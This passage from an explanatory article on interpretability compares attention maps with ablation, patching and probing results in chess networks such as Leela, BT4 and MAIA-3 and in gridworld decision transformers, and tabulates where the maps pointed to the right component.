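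Jenner and colleagues found the head in the third row by patching one head's output at a time. Head 12 of layer 12 (L12H12) had by far the largest average effect, and its map then suggested why. In 29.8 per cent of puzzles, the largest of its 4,096 attention weights was the one that the first move's target square placed on the third move's target square. Zeroing this single weight had a much larger effect than zeroing the other 4,095 together. The head apparently brings information about a future move to the square where the network decides the current one.

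For the experiment in the last row, the team first examined attention maps in random positions and identified 22 heads that follow knight moves, 27 that follow bishop moves and 29 that follow rook moves. If the network considers a rook move to h4, the rook heads should carry information from h4 to the squares the rook could reach from there. The team therefore zeroed the weights that other squares give to h4 in the rook heads, except the weight from the rook's current square, so that the network could still consider the move.

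This lowered the log-odds sharply in most puzzles. Zeroing the corresponding weights in the heads for other pieces, or for a random square, had little effect, so the drop doesn't come just from zeroing many weights. In this case researchers used the maps to find the right heads, but only the ablation showed that the network uses those heads to evaluate future moves.

The team also trained a probe, a small classifier that takes the network's internal values as input. It predicted the third move's target square with 92 per cent accuracy, compared with 15 per cent for a probe on an untrained copy of Leela.

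### Different puzzles depend on different heads

In 83 per cent of these puzzles, the opponent's reply lands on the target square of the first move, usually because the first move sacrifices a piece. In the rest, zeroing the single weight in L12H12 had less effect than zeroing the other 4,095. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, followed up by sorting puzzles by which moves end on the same square.

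L12H12 was the most important head when the first two moves shared a square and the third did not. When all three moves ended on the same square, two heads in layer 11 mattered more. When all three squares were different, patching any single head had little effect. Calling L12H12 the look-ahead head would therefore be too broad, even though that description fits most of the original puzzles.

L12H12 matters more when the sequence leads to checkmate, while L12H17 matters more in longer sequences without one. In longer puzzles, L12H12 also carries information from the fifth move and, more weakly, the seventh, which seems close to the limit of how far ahead the network looks.

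Cruz then took 609 puzzles in which Leela gives about equal probability to two good first moves. Patching the third move's square in one line often made the first move of the other line more likely, which suggests that the network evaluates both lines. L12H12 links the first and third squares even in some lines that Leela doesn't play, so a bright weight in its map doesn't predict which move the network will play.

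Probes could also find the squares of the opponent's replies, but patching those squares had no clear effect when they differed from the squares of the player's own moves. The network may encode the replies without using them directly, or it may use them in a way that patching one square can't reveal. Cruz leaves open whether this is planning or sophisticated pattern matching.

### A correct map and a wrong move

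The network can play the wrong move even when a head supplies the right information. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* reports 8,648 puzzles in which one of Leela's middle layers favours the correct move but the final output does not. The researchers found them with a logit lens, which applies the network's output stage to the values from an earlier layer to show which move the network would choose if it stopped there.

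In these puzzles, L12H12 works much as before. Zeroing its attention weight from the first move's target square to the third move's target square lowers the log-odds of the correct move by more than 1.5 in over 10 per cent of cases. In 61.6 per cent of cases, this one weight has a larger effect than the head's other 4,095 weights combined. In one mate-in-two puzzle, zeroing it reduces the probability of the correct move from 5.8 to 1.0 per cent. A map of the head would correctly show the future square that supports the winning move, even though Leela plays a different move.

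The correct move still ranks first after the last attention layer in 63.4 per cent of these puzzles, so in those the switch to a different move must come from the final feed-forward layer, which attention maps do not cover.

The researchers attribute the change to a learned preference for safe play. The network replaces the solution with a quiet move in 68.3 per cent of cases, even though its value stage rates the position after the correct move higher in 97.0 per cent. To test this, they made the network give less weight to reducing the opponent's threats by adding a vector to the layer 13 activations. This recovered 71.7 per cent of the lost solutions.

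On a separate set of 10,000 puzzles, Leela solved 519 more with the same change but failed 129 that it had solved before. It also solved 34.4 per cent of the puzzles that no layer had solved, so the change does more than reverse the final layer's effect. There is therefore stronger evidence for where the override happens than for why it happens.

### Splitting Leela into smaller parts

A single head can do several jobs at once, and its map shows neither the value vectors nor the feed-forward layers. In *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026) tried to address all of these problems in BT4, a newer Leela network. They trained replacement layers that imitate each attention and feed-forward layer using thousands of small units called features. Only a few features are active on any one square, which makes each easier to interpret.

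An attention feature has its own attention weights, like a head, but reduces each token's value vector to a single number. Token j's contribution to the feature on square i is then

contribution = Aᵢⱼ vⱼ

where A is the attention weight and v is that number. Like the vector lengths that Kobayashi and colleagues measured, these products show how much each square adds. Some features match simple rules. For example, one in layer 5 was active only on squares that the player's knight could reach, and it covered 61.3 per cent of such squares in the sample.

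In Lin and colleagues' main example, White can checkmate by capturing on h7 with the queen, supported by a bishop on d3. BT4 gives this move a probability of only 28.8 per cent, slightly less than it gives a pawn capture. They found three attention features, in layers 1, 7 and 8, that carry information about the bishop from d3 to h7. They also tested features for the black rook's defence and for White's pawn on g2.

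| Change | Probability of the checkmate |
|---|---|
| None | 28.8% |
| Zero the attention from d3 to h7 in the three bishop features | 23.4% |
| Subtract twice each bishop feature's contribution | 0.7% |
| Copy the rook-defence feature onto h7 | 9.3% |
| Remove the feature that detects the pawn on g2 | 90.6% |
| Remove the pawn itself | 91.7% |

Zeroing the attention that the map highlights has only a modest effect. Lin and colleagues suggest this is because similar features in several layers can replace one another. The drop to 0.7 per cent is weaker evidence than it looks, because subtracting a contribution once removes it, and subtracting it again pushes the network in the opposite direction.

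The rook test is more convincing. The feature marks squares that an enemy rook defends, and h7 isn't one of them. If the interpretation is right, copying the feature onto h7 should make the queen capture less attractive, and it did.

Apart from the double subtraction, the largest effect came from removing a feed-forward feature for the pawn on g2. This pawn seems to have nothing to do with the checkmate, yet without the feature the network chose the winning move almost every time. The feature is in the first layer and simply detects the player's own pawns, so removing it is close to taking the pawn off the board, and it is unsurprising that the two had similar results. Both results show that the pawn's presence makes the network less likely to choose the winning move. Lin and colleagues trace the pawn's influence through later features and suggest that the network gives too much weight to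 defending.

Across many positions, the 100 most influential features for the network's first and second choices overlapped by only 7 per cent on average. This is another reason to make a separate map for each move.

### Heads that matter more at higher ratings

A head's importance can change even when the network's weights stay fixed. The chess model MAIA-3 receives a player's rating as part of its input, so the same network imitates weak and strong players. Litman (2026), in *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer*, zeroed each of its 128 heads in turn at 19 ratings from 700 to 2500. He recorded the change in one move's logit and calculated the average depth of the effects:

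centre = Σ (layer × effect) / Σ effect

He focused on forks that attack the king and queen at once. In positions where the fork was the model's first choice at every rating, the centre moved 0.88 layers deeper for knight forks and a little over half a layer deeper for pawn, bishop and rook forks. The centre also shifted by 0.21 to 0.32 layers for bad moves that lose a piece, even though their probability fell as the rating rose. Growing confidence in a move therefore can't explain the whole pattern.

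The centre can move deeper even when early heads keep their full effect. Suppose the heads in layer 2 have a total effect of 3 and those in layer 6 an effect of 1, which puts the centre at layer 3. If the effect in layer 6 rises to 3 and layer 2 stays the same, the centre moves to layer 4. Litman found much the same pattern in MAIA-3, where head L2H8 kept a roughly constant effect while the effects of L5H2 and L7H12 on knight forks grew four- to eightfold.

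Litman looked at the attention maps of these heads only after ablation had identified them. L2H8 attends to valuable pieces that are diagonally close to one another, and its map changes little between positions. L5H2 attends along knight moves, often from a valuable piece to a square where a knight would fork it. L7H12 shows a similar but less clear pattern. The patterns for L2H8 and L5H2 make sense for forks, but Litman didn't zero the particular attention weights that should matter, whereas Jenner and colleagues did this in Leela.

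The published maps also come from a single position at a rating of 2400, so they can't show whether the heads' attention changes with the rating or only the effect of that attention changes. He measures one move's logit, which also includes effects shared by all moves.

### Action scores in a gridworld

Decision transformers have a comparable setting, the return-to-go. Joseph Bloom trained some on gridworld games and made one small enough to trace completely. It has one layer with two heads, and takes only a return-to-go and the current view as input. Its grid contains a goal and some obstacles that move at random. Bloom left out the normalisation steps, so the output token's final vector is the sum of contributions from its embedding, the two heads and the feed-forward layer.

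The lead of "forward" over "right" splits up in the same way:

z_forward − z_right = Σ x_c · (w_forward − w_right)

Here z is a logit, x_c is the vector from component c, and w is an action's output weights. Suppose there is an obstacle ahead and the embedding contributes 1.4, head 0 contributes −0.2, head 1 contributes −0.9 and the feed-forward layer contributes −0.6. The total is −0.3, so the agent turns right. Without head 1's contribution, the total would be 0.6 and the agent would walk into the obstacle.

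Bloom found that ablating head 1 made an agent with a high target hit obstacles. Part of the effect was indirect, because the feed-forward layer receives head 1's output and opposed "forward" less strongly after the ablation. A component's own term in the sum can therefore understate its importance.

The attention weights fit this account. When something is in front of the agent, head 1 shifts weight from the return-to-go to the current view, and an obstacle in that view lowers the score for "forward". Head 0 has a different function. An agent with a target of −1 normally avoids the goal, but without head 0 the agent entered it from above. Bloom regards these results as a proof of concept.

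*A Mechanistic Interpretability Analysis of a GridWorld Agent-Simulator (Part 1 of N)* describes his larger model, MemoryDT, which has 3 layers of 8 heads. The agent sees a ball or a key at the start, walks down a corridor and has to turn towards the matching object. In one first-layer head, later observations attend to the starting one, which shows the ball or key. Patching supports this reading. Replacing the key with a ball changed the logit difference between turning left and right from −0.07 to −8.3, and the information passed directly from the starting observation to the latest one.

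The effect of the return-to-go is harder to trace. Lowering the target from 0.9 to 0 visibly changed the same head's map, with many tokens now attending to one particular return token. But when Bloom patched components after changing the target, the feed-forward layer in layer 1 restored 87 per cent of the logit difference, while the one in layer 2 restored nothing. He found this odd and suspected a mistake. It is unclear how the change in the map leads to a different action.

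### Where the maps pointed to the right component

| Component | How researchers found it | How the map compares with the intervention |
|---|---|---|
| Leela's piece-movement heads | reading maps | the predicted weights affect the move |
| Leela's L12H12 | patching | the map shows which weight matters, but only in some puzzles |
| VPT's head 0.9 | ablation | the map doesn't suggest its effect on attacking |
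| VPT's key-frames | maximum over 64 heads | no separate test |
| MAIA-3's L5H2 | ablation | the map fits knight forks, but nobody has tested single weights |
| MemoryDT's starting observation | map and patching | both point to the same observation |
| Leela's final feed-forward layer | logit lens | no attention map can show it |

The maps were most useful when the rules of the game gave researchers a definite prediction to test. If a rook is going to h4, weights on h4 should matter in the rook heads but not in the knight heads. VPT could be tested in a similar way. Head 2.2 attends to the current frame when the agent looks up, so zeroing that weight should affect the agent's actions more in those frames than in others.

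All these tests concern the weights of single heads. None of the studies checked attention rollout, attention flow or gradient-weighted attention against ablations in the same agent, so the good results for Leela's piece-movement heads don't show that a map combining all 360 heads would be reliable.
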